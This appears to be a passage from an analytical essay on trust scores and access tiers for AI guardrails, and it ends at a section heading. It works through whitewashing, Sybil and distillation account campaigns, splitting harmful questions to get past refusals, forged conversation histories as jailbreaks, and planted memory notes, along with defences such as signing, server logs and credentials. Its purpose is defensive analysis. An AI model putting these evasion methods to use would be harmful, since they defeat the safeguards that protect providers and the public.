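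A provider could impose these dues as a period of restricted help, a fee or a demanding identity check. Modest dues are enough in the game, where cheating once gains 1, but an answer about how to make a pathogen more dangerous might be worth more to an attacker than any dues an honest newcomer would accept. Kerr and Cohen describe a related weakness that they call exit, in which a seller who plans to leave the market no longer needs his reputation and can cheat as much as possible. An attacker who needs only one answer is in this position from the start. Dues will therefore probably discourage repeated misuse much more than they discourage a single serious attempt.

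### Testing the direct trust formula

The Liverpool formula can be tested against these attacks with simple arithmetic. The example sets n to 5 and w to 0, with no time decay. The sliding window covers either every message or only the last ten. Hu and colleagues give no values for these settings, so the figures are illustrative.

| History | DT with long memory | DT with a window of ten |
|---|---|---|
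| 50 safe messages | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Then 3 unsafe messages | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Then 10 more safe messages | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| New account | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With long memory, the fifty safe messages keep the attacker's trust score high even after he starts sending unsafe requests. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and DT is his whole trust score, as it is for a user with a low-ranked authority. His score is 0.98 when he sends the first unsafe request, 0.89 at the second and 0.82 at the third, so he gets all three answers before it falls below the threshold.

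With a window of ten, the score falls faster. After one unsafe message it is already down to 0.63, so he gets only one answer. But the score also recovers faster. After three unsafe messages, the next seven safe ones don't change the score, because each pushes an older safe message out of the window. The eighth, ninth and tenth push out the unsafe ones, and the score rises from 0.33 to 0.45, 0.63 and 0.92. Increasing n would lower the score during this wait, but ten safe messages would still remove all effect of the misuse.

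With a ten-message window, users also cannot reach the paper's stricter example threshold of 0.95 through direct trust alone. That would require a window of at least 18 messages. The operator therefore has to choose between a short window, which limits how much good behaviour can raise the score, and a long one, which makes the score harder to restore after misuse.

Many attackers would find it easier to open a new account than to repair the old one, provided they can get whatever credential the old one had. Under the ten-message window, a new account starts at 0.50, while the punished account has 0.33. Under long memory, the punished account still has the higher score, but it needs 13 more safe messages to get back to 0.8, while a new account gets there after three.

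Hu and colleagues claim that attackers with limited histories have low direct trust, because their lack of earlier good behaviour raises suspicion. Their formula doesn't support this very well, since a new account needs only three harmless messages to reach the 0.8 threshold. They also say that periodic resets of direct trust and stricter penalties prevent attackers from regaining access with harmless queries, but they don't specify what value a reset restores. If it restores the starting value, it would raise the punished account from 0.33 to 0.50 and erase most of a well-behaved user's record.

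Setting w to 0 leaves out interaction consistency (IC), which measures how similar the current message is to recent ones. In principle, IC could catch someone who switches suddenly from recipes to malware. But with w at 1, IC adds at most 1 to the numerator, so after fifty safe messages it can change the score by only about 0.02. Giving it more weight would reward a user for repeating a harmless question, since identical messages have the highest possible consistency.

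### Making trust harder to earn and easier to lose

The usual response to on-off attacks is to let trust rise slowly and fall quickly. Salehi-Abari and White studied the AER scheme, which also adjusts the two speeds after every bad act, so that later good acts raise trust less and later bad acts lower it more. Suppose a good act initially closes a tenth of the gap to full trust, the initial penalty is 0.2, and the rate of adjustment is 0.1. By their formula, the first five bad acts would take 4, 8, 15, 30 and 66 good acts to repair. The con-man can still recover each time, but the number of good acts needed roughly doubles, whereas in the beta system it stays the same.

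Harsh penalties also leave honest users little room for classifier errors. In the Liverpool formula with n at 5, a user can keep a long-run score of 0.8 only if the guardrail marks at most one message in 21 as unsafe. For 0.95, the limit is one in 96. Somebody who writes about gardening will easily stay within these limits, but a security researcher may not, because their ordinary questions look suspicious. If the guardrail lowers DT for every sensitive question, as it did in the simulation by Hu and colleagues, an honest specialist must send as many harmless messages as an attacker to keep a score of 0.8, which is 20 for each sensitive question.

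Hoffman and colleagues describe two systems that treat recent misbehaviour differently. TrustGuard, for peer-to-peer networks, gives it extra weight so that earlier good behaviour can't hide it. CORE, for mobile networks, gives older observations more weight so that an occasional lapse has little effect. CORE's approach suits a network where an honest device may have lost its connection. A guardrail has more reason to follow TrustGuard, since a verified user who suddenly starts asking for malware may have turned malicious or lost control of the account. The first response should still be a temporary restriction, because the classifier may have made a mistake.

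AER does nothing to prevent whitewashing, because a new account starts again with the original speeds. It may even encourage whitewashing, since a new account becomes more attractive as AER makes a damaged score harder to repair.

### Weighting acts by what is at stake

The natural defence against value imbalance is to give important acts more weight. Jøsang and Ismail let the weight of feedback depend on the value of the transaction, so that negligible sales can't influence a rating too much. If a harmless chat message counted for a tenth of an ordinary good act, a newcomer would need 30 such messages to reach a score of 0.8, and 180 to reach 0.95.

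Kerr and Cohen tested a marketplace design called Basic Trunits, in which each sale ties up some of the seller's units of trust, in proportion to its price, until the buyer reports back. An honest seller gets the units back with a little extra, and a dishonest one loses them. The value imbalance attack earned 35.3% of an honest seller's profit under this design, compared with 126.2% under the beta system. Re-entry (whitewashing) still earned 291.7%, because every new account received some units to start with. This is good evidence that weighting trust by stakes can make value imbalance less profitable than honest selling, but that it doesn't prevent whitewashing.

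Good behaviour is harder for a language model provider to confirm than for a marketplace. When a seller delivers an expensive camera, the buyer can confirm it, and the seller has shown that she is honest when a lot is at stake. When a virologist gets a sensitive answer, the provider usually can't see what she does with it, so a responsible scientist and a patient attacker leave the same record. The provider can therefore weight serious misuse heavily, but it has little evidence of good behaviour when a lot is at stake. If it also gives trivial messages very little weight, as it should, good behaviour will barely raise the score.

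### Starting newcomers lower

The Liverpool formula would treat newcomers more cautiously if the 2 in its denominator were a 10. A new account would then start at 0.10 and need 35 safe messages to reach 0.8, where it now needs three. This longer climb is a form of dues, and it changes what an attacker does after misuse. With n at 5, an account with fifty safe messages and two unsafe ones would need 25 more safe messages to get back to 0.8. That is fewer than a new account needs, so the attacker has a reason to keep the old account, along with its record of misuse. After a third unsafe message he would need 45, and opening a new account would again be quicker. In general, a penalty can't set an attacker back further than opening a new account would, however severe it is.

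Hoffman and colleagues note that many systems struggle to balance easy admission with resistance to attack. Every honest newcomer has to wait while building a trust score, including those who need help urgently, such as an engineer at a small company who discovers an intrusion on the day she opens her account. Charging a fee instead would let her in at once, but Friedman and Resnick point out that fees exclude people who would get only a little value from the system. For a security tier, these might be students and volunteers who maintain free software.

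Their preferred alternative is an identifier that each person can get only once. A certificate provider would give everybody a single identifier for each setting, unrelated to their real name, and would refuse to replace it. The language model provider could then enforce a ban without knowing who the user is, which would reduce the privacy risk of storing real identities with conversations. Friedman and Resnick show how to build such certificates with standard encryption. The certificate provider still has to make sure that nobody gets two identifiers for the same setting, since an attacker who gets a second one can whitewash as before.

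### Limiting what behaviour can unlock

These changes only increase the number of harmless messages an attacker has to send. Keeping the formula secret doesn't help much either. Kerr and Cohen's attackers beat every system in the study without knowing which one they faced, and someone attacking a guardrail can send far more harmless messages than they are likely to need.

Capping the trust a user can earn through behaviour alone deals with this more directly. A clean record might give a user higher usage limits, or fewer unnecessary refusals on mildly sensitive subjects, while anything seriously dangerous would require a credential. The attacker can still perform value imbalance, but his trivial messages can only earn him access that the provider could tolerate his having. The forgetting factor and the short window also cap the score as a side effect, at about 0.92 in the examples above.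 An explicit cap is better because the operator can set it separately for each subject without shortening the system's memory.

A cap on the trust users can earn through past behaviour excludes capable people whom no recognised authority will vouch for. A self-taught security researcher, for example, could use the system responsibly for years without ever reaching the higher tier. Approving such people by hand, as Wybitul suggests, would reduce this problem. Even without manual approval, a cap is better than letting anyone with enough patience earn access to the most dangerous material.

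### Permanent records and rehabilitation

With decay and sliding windows, all misuse eventually stops counting against a user. A provider could instead keep serious violations in a separate permanent record, which harmless messages can't dilute or push out. This would end the on-off attack for those violations. If the provider caught a user trying to build malware, the violation would stay on his record however many harmless messages he sent afterwards.

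Permanent records also preserve mistakes, including misread requests and misuse by someone who stole the account. Hu and colleagues argue for "trust rehabilitation", which they compare to programmes that let people who have defaulted on debts gradually regain credit through consistent good behaviour. There is also a security argument for rehabilitation, because a user with no prospect of recovering his access gains nothing by behaving well on that account and has a strong incentive to look for another.

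The comparison with credit is only partly convincing. Repaying a loan costs money and is the behaviour the next lender cares about, and neither is true of sending harmless messages. Letting users regain trust is reasonable, but it should depend on evidence that is harder to produce, such as a new identity check, confirmation from an employer or an explanation that a human reviewer accepts. The Liverpool design could already support this, because its strictest setting ends the session and may lock the account until the user passes further verification.

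The provider could keep the record of a serious violation permanently while allowing the restriction to end after such a review. If the user did it again, the reviewer would know it was the second time. Because a permanent mark can do so much damage, a person should confirm the violation before it is permanently recorded, and the user should be able to see the mark and appeal it. Human review is expensive, but serious violations should be rare enough to make it affordable, unlike the ordinary bad marks that a classifier assigns every day.

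## One party behind many accounts

Trust scores, penalties and permanent records are tied to accounts, so they restrain a person only if that person has a single account or the provider can tell which accounts are theirs. In a Sybil attack, one party controls many accounts that the system treats as separate people. Unlike a whitewasher, a Sybil attacker uses many accounts at once and may never damage the reputation of any of them.

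### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. The purpose was distillation, training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. The developers wanted to copy Claude's abilities, mainly in coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. Although they were not trying to climb an access tier, the case shows how little a provider may notice when it judges accounts one at a time.

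| Developer | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

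The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy programmer could easily produce, but they were spread unevenly. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, of several types, while Anthropic found one proxy network, a business that resells access to Claude, running more than 20,000 at once. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

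TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three developers had answered the allegations publicly or replied to requests for comment. A Fudan University memo (2026), which does not represent the developers, notes that Anthropic framed the matter as one of national security and used it to support American controls on chip exports. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and its post describes the evidence without publishing it. A joint report by the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, described by Caixin Global (2026), lends some support by making similar allegations against six Chinese companies, including these three. For access tiers, the number of accounts matters more than who was behind them, and a provider is well placed to count its own accounts.

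In response, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts, and it shared technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud companies. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. Like access tiers, these routes depend on a claim about who the user is.

The campaigns grew despite the new checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. The checks evidently didn't stop a well-funded operator, though they may have stopped other attempts that nobody has counted.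 Anthropic also reports seeing no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

### Douceur's result

The name "Sybil attack" comes from work on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share storage or calculations without a central operator. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines so that one malicious machine can't destroy it. If those machines are really one machine using several identities, the copies give no protection. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always present several, except under unrealistic conditions.

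Douceur's model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can break the encryption, and attackers can't block anyone else. Even then, a participant without a trusted authority can tell newcomers apart only by testing them directly or by accepting the word of identities it has already admitted. A direct test makes each newcomer use a limited resource, for example by solving a computing puzzle. Douceur proved four limits on these methods.

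- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present at least ρ identities. If a puzzle keeps the slowest honest laptop busy for an hour, someone with 1,000 times its computing power can pass as 1,000 people.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the number is unlimited. Even the slow laptop could solve one puzzle after another and create 8,760 identities in a year.
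- If a newcomer needs q existing identities to vouch for it, q dishonest participants can admit as many invented ones as they like.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can present as many identities as the number of honest participants divided by q. With 100 honest participants and five vouchers required, that is 20.

To avoid this, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of dishonest or faulty participants. Douceur considers these conditions impossible to justify or achieve in a large system.

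A language model provider is in a better position because it can act as the central authority or rely on another one. Providers may therefore still be able to prevent Sybil attacks, but the theorem implies that somebody has to establish that each account belongs to a different party, and that puzzles or recommendations from existing users aren't enough to establish this.

Douceur also warns about systems that depend on an authority without keeping that dependence in mind. One storage network identified machines partly by their IP addresses, so it relied on the bodies that hand those addresses out. An unrelated proposal for a privacy feature in internet addresses would have removed much of that protection. A provider that asks only for an email address and a payment card similarly relies on email companies and card issuers not to give one person thousands of each. The first pool of accounts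 that Anthropic linked to Alibaba used convenience and privacy products that weaken identity checks they were not designed to affect: disposable email addresses, virtual card payments and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

### Why each record stays clean

The direct trust formula from the Liverpool guardrail shows what an attacker gains by splitting a task. Suppose again that n is 5, the threshold is 0.8, nothing decays, and direct trust is the whole trust score. The attacker wants answers to 20 requests that the guardrail will mark as bad after answering them, and he is willing to send 60 harmless messages.

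On one account, he gets three answers, because his score is 0.85 before the third bad request but 0.79 before the fourth. If he opens 20 accounts and sends three harmless messages from each, every account reaches exactly 0.80 and gets one answer, for 20 in total. He would need to send 383 harmless messages to get that many from one account. The guardrail recognises every bad request in both cases, but when he uses 20 accounts, each penalty falls on an account he has finished using.

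If the guardrail doesn't flag the requests as bad, there is no penalty. Anthropic gives an approximation of a typical distillation prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. That request is unobjectionable on its own. An account with 670 such exchanges and no bad marks would have a direct trust score above 0.99.

The requests sent through these accounts can even be genuine. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Each account sent fewer than six requests a day on average, and the requests were written by real people for ordinary reasons. A system that scored those accounts by their content would have had almost no evidence against them.

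### Judging a user by many requests

The splitting attack also works inside a single account if the guardrail checks each request separately. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the attack works and tests stateful defences, which remember a user's earlier requests. In the paper, the attacker uses a weak model without safeguards to split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, sends the parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and uses the weak model to combine the strong model's answers.

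The test needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and the strong model would refuse to answer. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test set to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. The same process produced 15 in cybersecurity.

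GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. With up to 12 requests per question, the best splitting attack raised this to 50.6%. The best ordinary jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing, reached 18.7%. The weak model scored about 30% when it did every step itself, so GPT-5's answers added roughly 20 percentage points. The gains were smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions.

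The paper measures detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The detectors were Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small model built to classify unsafe text, and Llama-3-70B, a larger general model.

| Detector | What it reads | AUC against splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, as released | One request | 0.60 |
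| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on the attack | One request | 0.76 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on the attack | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

A detector that reads only a user's latest requests fails when the attacker adds enough harmless ones to push the earlier fragments out. The same padding clears a sliding window in a trust score. Brown and colleagues instead scored every request in simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious. Harmless requests can't displace anything from that list. The larger model gained much more from the list than the smaller one, so a stronger current model would probably do better still. However, heavy padding with harmless requests raised the false alarm rate considerably.

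An AUC of 0.86 is good enough to help choose which users to examine more closely, but not to justify automatic bans. If the scores of honest and malicious users followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC could catch about 78% of malicious users while flagging about 22% of honest ones. Among 10,000 users of whom 100 were malicious, it would flag about 78 malicious users and 2,200 honest ones.

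The defence also assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one stable identifier. An attacker who sends 30 fragments from 30 accounts puts one fragment in each list. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this gap but don't test it. They argue that opening accounts takes effort and money, that switching between them may look odd, and that providers may want stricter identity or payment checks for this reason.

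### Linking the accounts

The obvious extension is to group accounts that seem to belong together and keep one list of suspicious requests for the whole group. The February campaigns suggest grouping accounts by payment methods, timing, IP addresses, request metadata and near-identical prompts. Anthropic became suspicious of the data analyst prompt when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

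Distillation is unusually easy to detect by linking accounts, because the attacker needs an enormous number of exchanges. Somebody with one dangerous question needs far fewer, at most 12 in the test by Brown and colleagues. Twelve requests from 12 accounts with different cards and connections leave hardly any pattern to find. Success against distillers is therefore weak evidence that linking accounts would work against someone misusing a security or biology tier.

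Linking can also group separate parties together by mistake. Students on the same course may share a network and send nearly identical prompts on the same evening because they have the same assignment. A single account may also carry traffic from several parties. Some accounts in the pools Alibaba used, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A group built around such an account would combine the records of organisations that only used the same reseller.

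Anthropic now tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together instead of banning them individually. When it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require identity verification, and it bans accounts that fail. This spares most users an identity check, and an honest student whom the system has wrongly grouped can clear herself by passing one. Verification doesn't help with accounts that never look suspicious.

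### Making each account expensive

A provider can also require something scarce before it opens an account or grants a tier. These requirements differ in what an attacker must obtain for each extra account and in the burden they place on honest users.

| Requirement | What an extra account takes | What the provider learns | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Another card number | Billing details | People without a suitable card |
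| Verified organisation | Another company or institution, real or sham | The user's employer | Independent researchers and volunteers |
| One verified person per account | Another person, or a false identity that passes | The user's legal identity | People without accepted documents, or who need anonymity |
| Personhood credential | Another person's credential | That the holder is one distinct person | People whom no issuer serves |

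Payment is the weakest of these. If every account needs a $20 deposit that the user can spend on requests, 24,000 accounts require $480,000, but a distiller can spend it all on requests he wanted to buy anyway. A separate fee that buys nothing would add a real cost, though a large company might pay it more easily than a student would. Users can also avoid paying by using stolen cards, as Anthropic reports that proxy services do.

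A provider that verifies organisations can keep one record for everyone an organisation employs, so 500 staff accounts don't each start with a clean record. But an organisation can be a front. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The provider therefore needs to know who controls a company and what it does, as well as whether it exists.

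Requiring one verified person per account makes it much harder still for one party to run many accounts. Wybitul puts the price of an identity service at under $2 a user, so checking 24,000 people would cost less than $48,000. Finding 24,000 people, or that many false identities that pass the check, would be much harder than paying that fee. The requirement does much less to stop someone who needs 12 accounts and has 12 willing friends. A large company could also ask its employees to enrol.

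### Personhood credentials

With this kind of verification, the provider knows exactly who is asking each question. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that avoids this by proving that its holder is one distinct person without revealing which one. The credential is similar to Friedman and Resnick's proposal for a single, irreplaceable identifier per person in each setting.

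In a typical design, an issuer such as a government office checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. It then gives her a credential that she keeps on her device. When she signs up with a language model provider, the device produces a cryptographic proof that the credential is valid, along with a pseudonym that is always the same for that provider and different for every other provider. The provider can keep a trust score under the pseudonym. If the cryptography works as intended, the issuer can't see where she uses the credential.

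This answers Douceur's problem, since an authority vouches that the identities are distinct. But a tier would still need evidence of a user's profession, which may reveal much of what the pseudonym hides. For example, a certificate in a rare speciality from a small country could narrow the holder down to a handful of people.

Critics can also object that the pseudonym protects less than it appears to, because people identify themselves in what they write. According to Anthropic, the requests that Xiaomi replayed through Claude contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of its users, although the accounts belonged to proxy services. This problem seems to apply to any account, and a provider holding a passport scan would also know the user's legal name. But that supports the credential only as a replacement for identity documents. For services that currently ask for neither,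 the credential adds a stable label that links one person's requests.

Once such credentials exist, governments and companies may demand them everywhere, which would make it difficult to use the internet anonymously and give issuers the power to shut people out. Having several independent issuers would reduce that power, but someone who qualified with five of them could then get five accounts instead of one. That may be acceptable, since the distillation campaigns used thousands of accounts, but five would still help someone who has only a dozen fragments to send.

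Exclusion is harder to deal with. Refugees without papers, people without a smartphone and citizens of countries with no trusted issuer might be unable to get a credential. If a user loses a credential, replacing it with a fresh identity enables whitewashing, but refusing to replace it locks out honest people. The issuer could solve this by reissuing the same pseudonyms, but it would need a secure way to recover them without being able to track the user. A mistaken ban also does more harm under this system than under any other, because the user can't open another account.

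Providers can limit these harms by asking for a credential only when someone applies for a higher tier or an account shows signs of coordinated misuse. They could also accept other evidence from people who can't get a credential. But every alternative route gives an attacker another way to try to enrol twice, and if two routes don't share records, their operators can't tell that the same person has used both.

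## Altered conversation records and stored memory

An attacker who pads his history still has to send every message in it, whether he uses one account or many. If the system reads the history from the user's computer, he can write a fake one instead.

An attacker can alter the conversation record because many model interfaces are stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing between requests. To continue a conversation, the client (the app or program that sends the requests) resends all the earlier messages with the new one and labels each as coming from the user or the model. The model keeps no record of its earlier replies, so it cannot distinguish them, from the text alone, from messages that someone else wrote and labeled as the model's.

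Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default and notes that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". In the sample code in OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the developer writes the model's line in a knock-knock joke, and the model continues from there. Writing the model's earlier messages has legitimate uses, such as showing it what format its answers should take.

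Altering the conversation history in a request would invalidate any trust score the operator computed from it. Under the Liverpool formula, a new account can raise its score from 0.50 to 0.95 by including eighteen invented harmless exchanges in its first request. With the penalty weight n set to 5, an account with eighteen good interactions and two bad ones rises from 0.63 to 0.95 if the client leaves out the bad ones. Increasing the penalty makes no difference, because the omitted interactions never reach the formula.

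Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), a post that accompanies a paper by Russinovich and Salem, reports that most of the leading models tested produced restricted content when the client supplied a false conversation history. Those models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may be harder to mislead, but they still can't check who wrote the history.

Microsoft adds that ChatGPT and its own Copilot are not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their servers. The risk therefore depends on the interface as well as the model. A clinic that builds a chatbot on a stateless interface can prevent patients from altering conversations by storing them on its own server rather than in the patient's browser. The model provider usually can't tell which design the clinic chose.

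Microsoft proposes that commercial services keep some conversation history on the server and sign the history that clients hold. It also recommends filtering inputs and outputs. An output filter is useful here because it can examine the answer regardless of the history that led to it.

### Keeping the record on the server

With server-side history, the server stores each turn as it happens and gives the conversation an identifier. The client then sends only the identifier and the new message. The server checks that the conversation belongs to the account, loads its own copy and adds the new turn, so the client cannot rewrite earlier turns.

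VentureBeat dates the industry's shift towards this arrangement to OpenAI's Responses API of March 2025, with Google following later. The main motive was to simplify building software agents for long tasks, so the security benefit is largely a side effect. The table draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides and Google's *Interactions overview*.

| Interface | Server-side history | How long the server keeps it |
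|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Messages API | Optional, in beta | A thread expires 5 minutes after its last request; deletion follows within an hour of last use |
| OpenAI Responses API | Optional | 30 days by default for single responses; no such limit for conversation objects |
| Google Interactions API | On by default | 55 days for paying customers, 1 day for others |

All three companies still accept a conversation history sent by the client, so an attacker can use that option unless the provider disables it for sensitive tiers. A conversation stored on the server can also contain false history if the first request is allowed to include invented model replies, so the server has to record which turns the model produced and which came from outside.

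Google's version stores the messages but not the system instructions (the developer's standing orders to the model) or the list of tools, so the client has to supply both again with each request. A genuine conversation can therefore continue under instructions the model did not have when it wrote its earlier replies.

Many customers don't want the provider to keep their conversations. OpenAI and Google let developers turn storage off, but developers who do this at Google can't continue a conversation from a stored turn. Hospitals and security firms have good reasons to turn storage off, and they are also among the most likely to apply for a higher tier.

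### Signing each turn

Signatures suit these customers better because the client can keep the conversation while the server detects any change to it. When the model finishes a reply, the server computes a signature from the text and a secret key, then sends it with the reply. The client returns both with its next request. The server recomputes the signature and accepts the reply only if the two signatures match.

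In a toy version, the key is the four numbers 3, 7, 2 and 9. The server multiplies the length of each word by the corresponding number and adds up the results.

| Reply | Calculation | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot share that | 3×1 + 7×6 + 2×5 + 9×4 | 91 |
| I can share that | 3×1 + 7×3 + 2×5 + 9×4 | 70 |

The server sends the first reply with the signature 91. If the client changes "cannot" to "can" and returns the sentence with the same signature, the server computes 70, which doesn't match 91, and rejects the sentence. The client can't compute the new signature without the key.

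This toy scheme is easy to break. Replacing "share" with any other five-letter word leaves the signature at 91, and an attacker could work out the key from a few signed replies. With standard methods such as HMAC, changing one letter produces an unrelated signature, and collecting signed replies doesn't help an attacker find the key.

These defenses don't help much when someone runs an open model on their own machine, because that person controls everything the model reads. Microsoft thinks a fix would require changing the model's input architecture to accommodate signatures. This limitation matters less for access tiers, because someone with a private copy of a model has no tier to bypass. A company that hosts an open model for others can hold the signing key itself.

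### Stopping the reuse of genuine turns

A signature that covers only the reply shows that the model once wrote those words, but not in which conversation or in answer to what. Someone could place a genuine "yes" after a different question and change its meaning. The server therefore has to sign the reply together with the conversation it belongs to and the message it answers.

| What the server signs with the reply | What this prevents |
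|---|---|
| The account | Borrowing a reply from someone else's conversation |
| The conversation and turn number | Moving a reply to another place |
| Everything that came before it | Rewording the question or removing a turn from the middle |
| The time | Reusing a reply long after the user lost the tier that allowed it |

Signatures don't prevent the client from leaving off the end of a conversation. If the model refused a request at turn seven and the client resends only the first six turns, every signature is still valid but the refusal is gone. Chat apps do the same thing for legitimate reasons when a user goes back to reword a question. To detect the missing turn, the server has to store at least the number of the latest turn.

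Anthropic checks one part of the conversation, the model's reasoning, for alteration. Its interface returns the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which developers send back with later requests. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a block's signature verified that Claude had generated it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a much stricter check, which requires a block to come back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Each block also records the one before it, so removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones.

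Anthropic's stated reason is that distillers were editing earlier turns to extract Claude's reasoning. On four recent models, a thinking block now works only in the account that created it or a linked one, which makes it harder for a banned distiller to move transcripts to new accounts. The stricter check covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Honest newcomers therefore face a burden that established customers don't, much as Friedman and Resnick's model predicts.

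A guardrail still can't treat past replies in such a request as evidence, because the check protects the reasoning, and a reply without a thinking block has no signature to verify. Anthropic's models after Claude 4.5 reject a request that ends with a partly written reply for the model to continue, but developers can still write earlier replies. Google's check covers less. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, Gemini 3 requires signatures on tool calls within the current turn and doesn't validate previous turns.

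### What strict integrity costs honest developers

Developers routinely edit conversation histories for ordinary reasons. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the oldest turns with a summary, a process developers call compaction. Some programs add a short reminder to each request and delete it from the next. Others update the system prompt with the current time, or add a tool once the user has logged in. A developer can also fail Anthropic's check without editing anything, if the conversation links to a "latest screenshot" and the image at that link has changed.

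Anthropic offers replacements for most of these, including compaction on its own servers and appending new instructions instead of rewriting old ones. Switching takes programming work. A developer who isn't ready can have the interface drop the affected thinking blocks, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can use significantly more output tokens, which customers pay for.

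Signature checks can also fail by accident. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reported a rise in invalid-signature errors that took more than two hours to fix. Meanwhile, the company advised customers not to mix traffic between its own service and Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on a Google forum, a developer describes an agent that crashed because the database had apparently removed the signatures before saving the conversation.

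If a security tier rejected every history that failed a check, errors like these could lock out a legitimate team while it was responding to an intrusion. A milder rule would accept unsigned turns but treat them as the user's own words. The developer could still send a summary of the first hundred turns, and the guardrail would give it no more weight than any other claim by the user. This rule would be enough for most purposes if the trust score comes from a source outside the conversation history.

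### Computing trust from the server's own log

The server handles every request, even on a stateless interface, so it can log the account, the time, the guardrail's decision and whether a classifier marked the request as bad. If it computes the trust score from that log alone, the new account with eighteen invented exchanges has no logged interactions and stays at 0.50, and the account that left out its two bad requests stays at 0.63.

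The server has to count each request only once. A client resends the old messages every time it continues a conversation, so a server that counted them again would credit the user for the same harmless question at every turn.

A basic log needs only counts and verdicts, so a provider could keep one for customers who don't want it to store their messages. But the detectors that Brown and colleagues tested keep a user's most suspicious requests, so they need the text of the messages, as does anyone who reviews an appeal.

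Logging protects the score but doesn't stop a false history from influencing the model's answer to the current request. To prevent that, the provider still needs signatures, server-side history or a good output filter.

### Stored memory

Many assistants also save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. Microsoft says assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT remember things like preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions. Signing the conversation doesn't prevent false notes, because a note from an unaltered conversation can still be false.

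Suppose a user mentions in March that she is a doctor, and the assistant saves the note "this user is a verified clinician", perhaps because she asked for that wording or because the software summarized her sentence inaccurately. In June she opens a new conversation and asks about dangerous combinations of drugs. The system adds the note to the model's input, where it looks like the provider's own information about her. The model could see in March that she was making a claim, but the note presents that claim as verified even though nobody has checked it.

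Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) warns that attackers can plant memories that influence an assistant after the original context is gone, when users are less aware of them. The attacker may be an outsider who hides text in a document that the assistant reads. With access tiers, the account holder is the more likely attacker, because they benefit from a memory that exaggerates their standing.

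*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) deals with assistants whose stored notes go wrong through ordinary conversation, without anyone intending it, for example when a note records a user's past habits as permission for future actions. Its defence, StateGuard, compares the memory before and after an exchange and audits the changes before the system saves them. An audit like this could keep the word "verified" out of a note when the conversation contains only the user's own statement.

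### Keeping claims apart from verified facts

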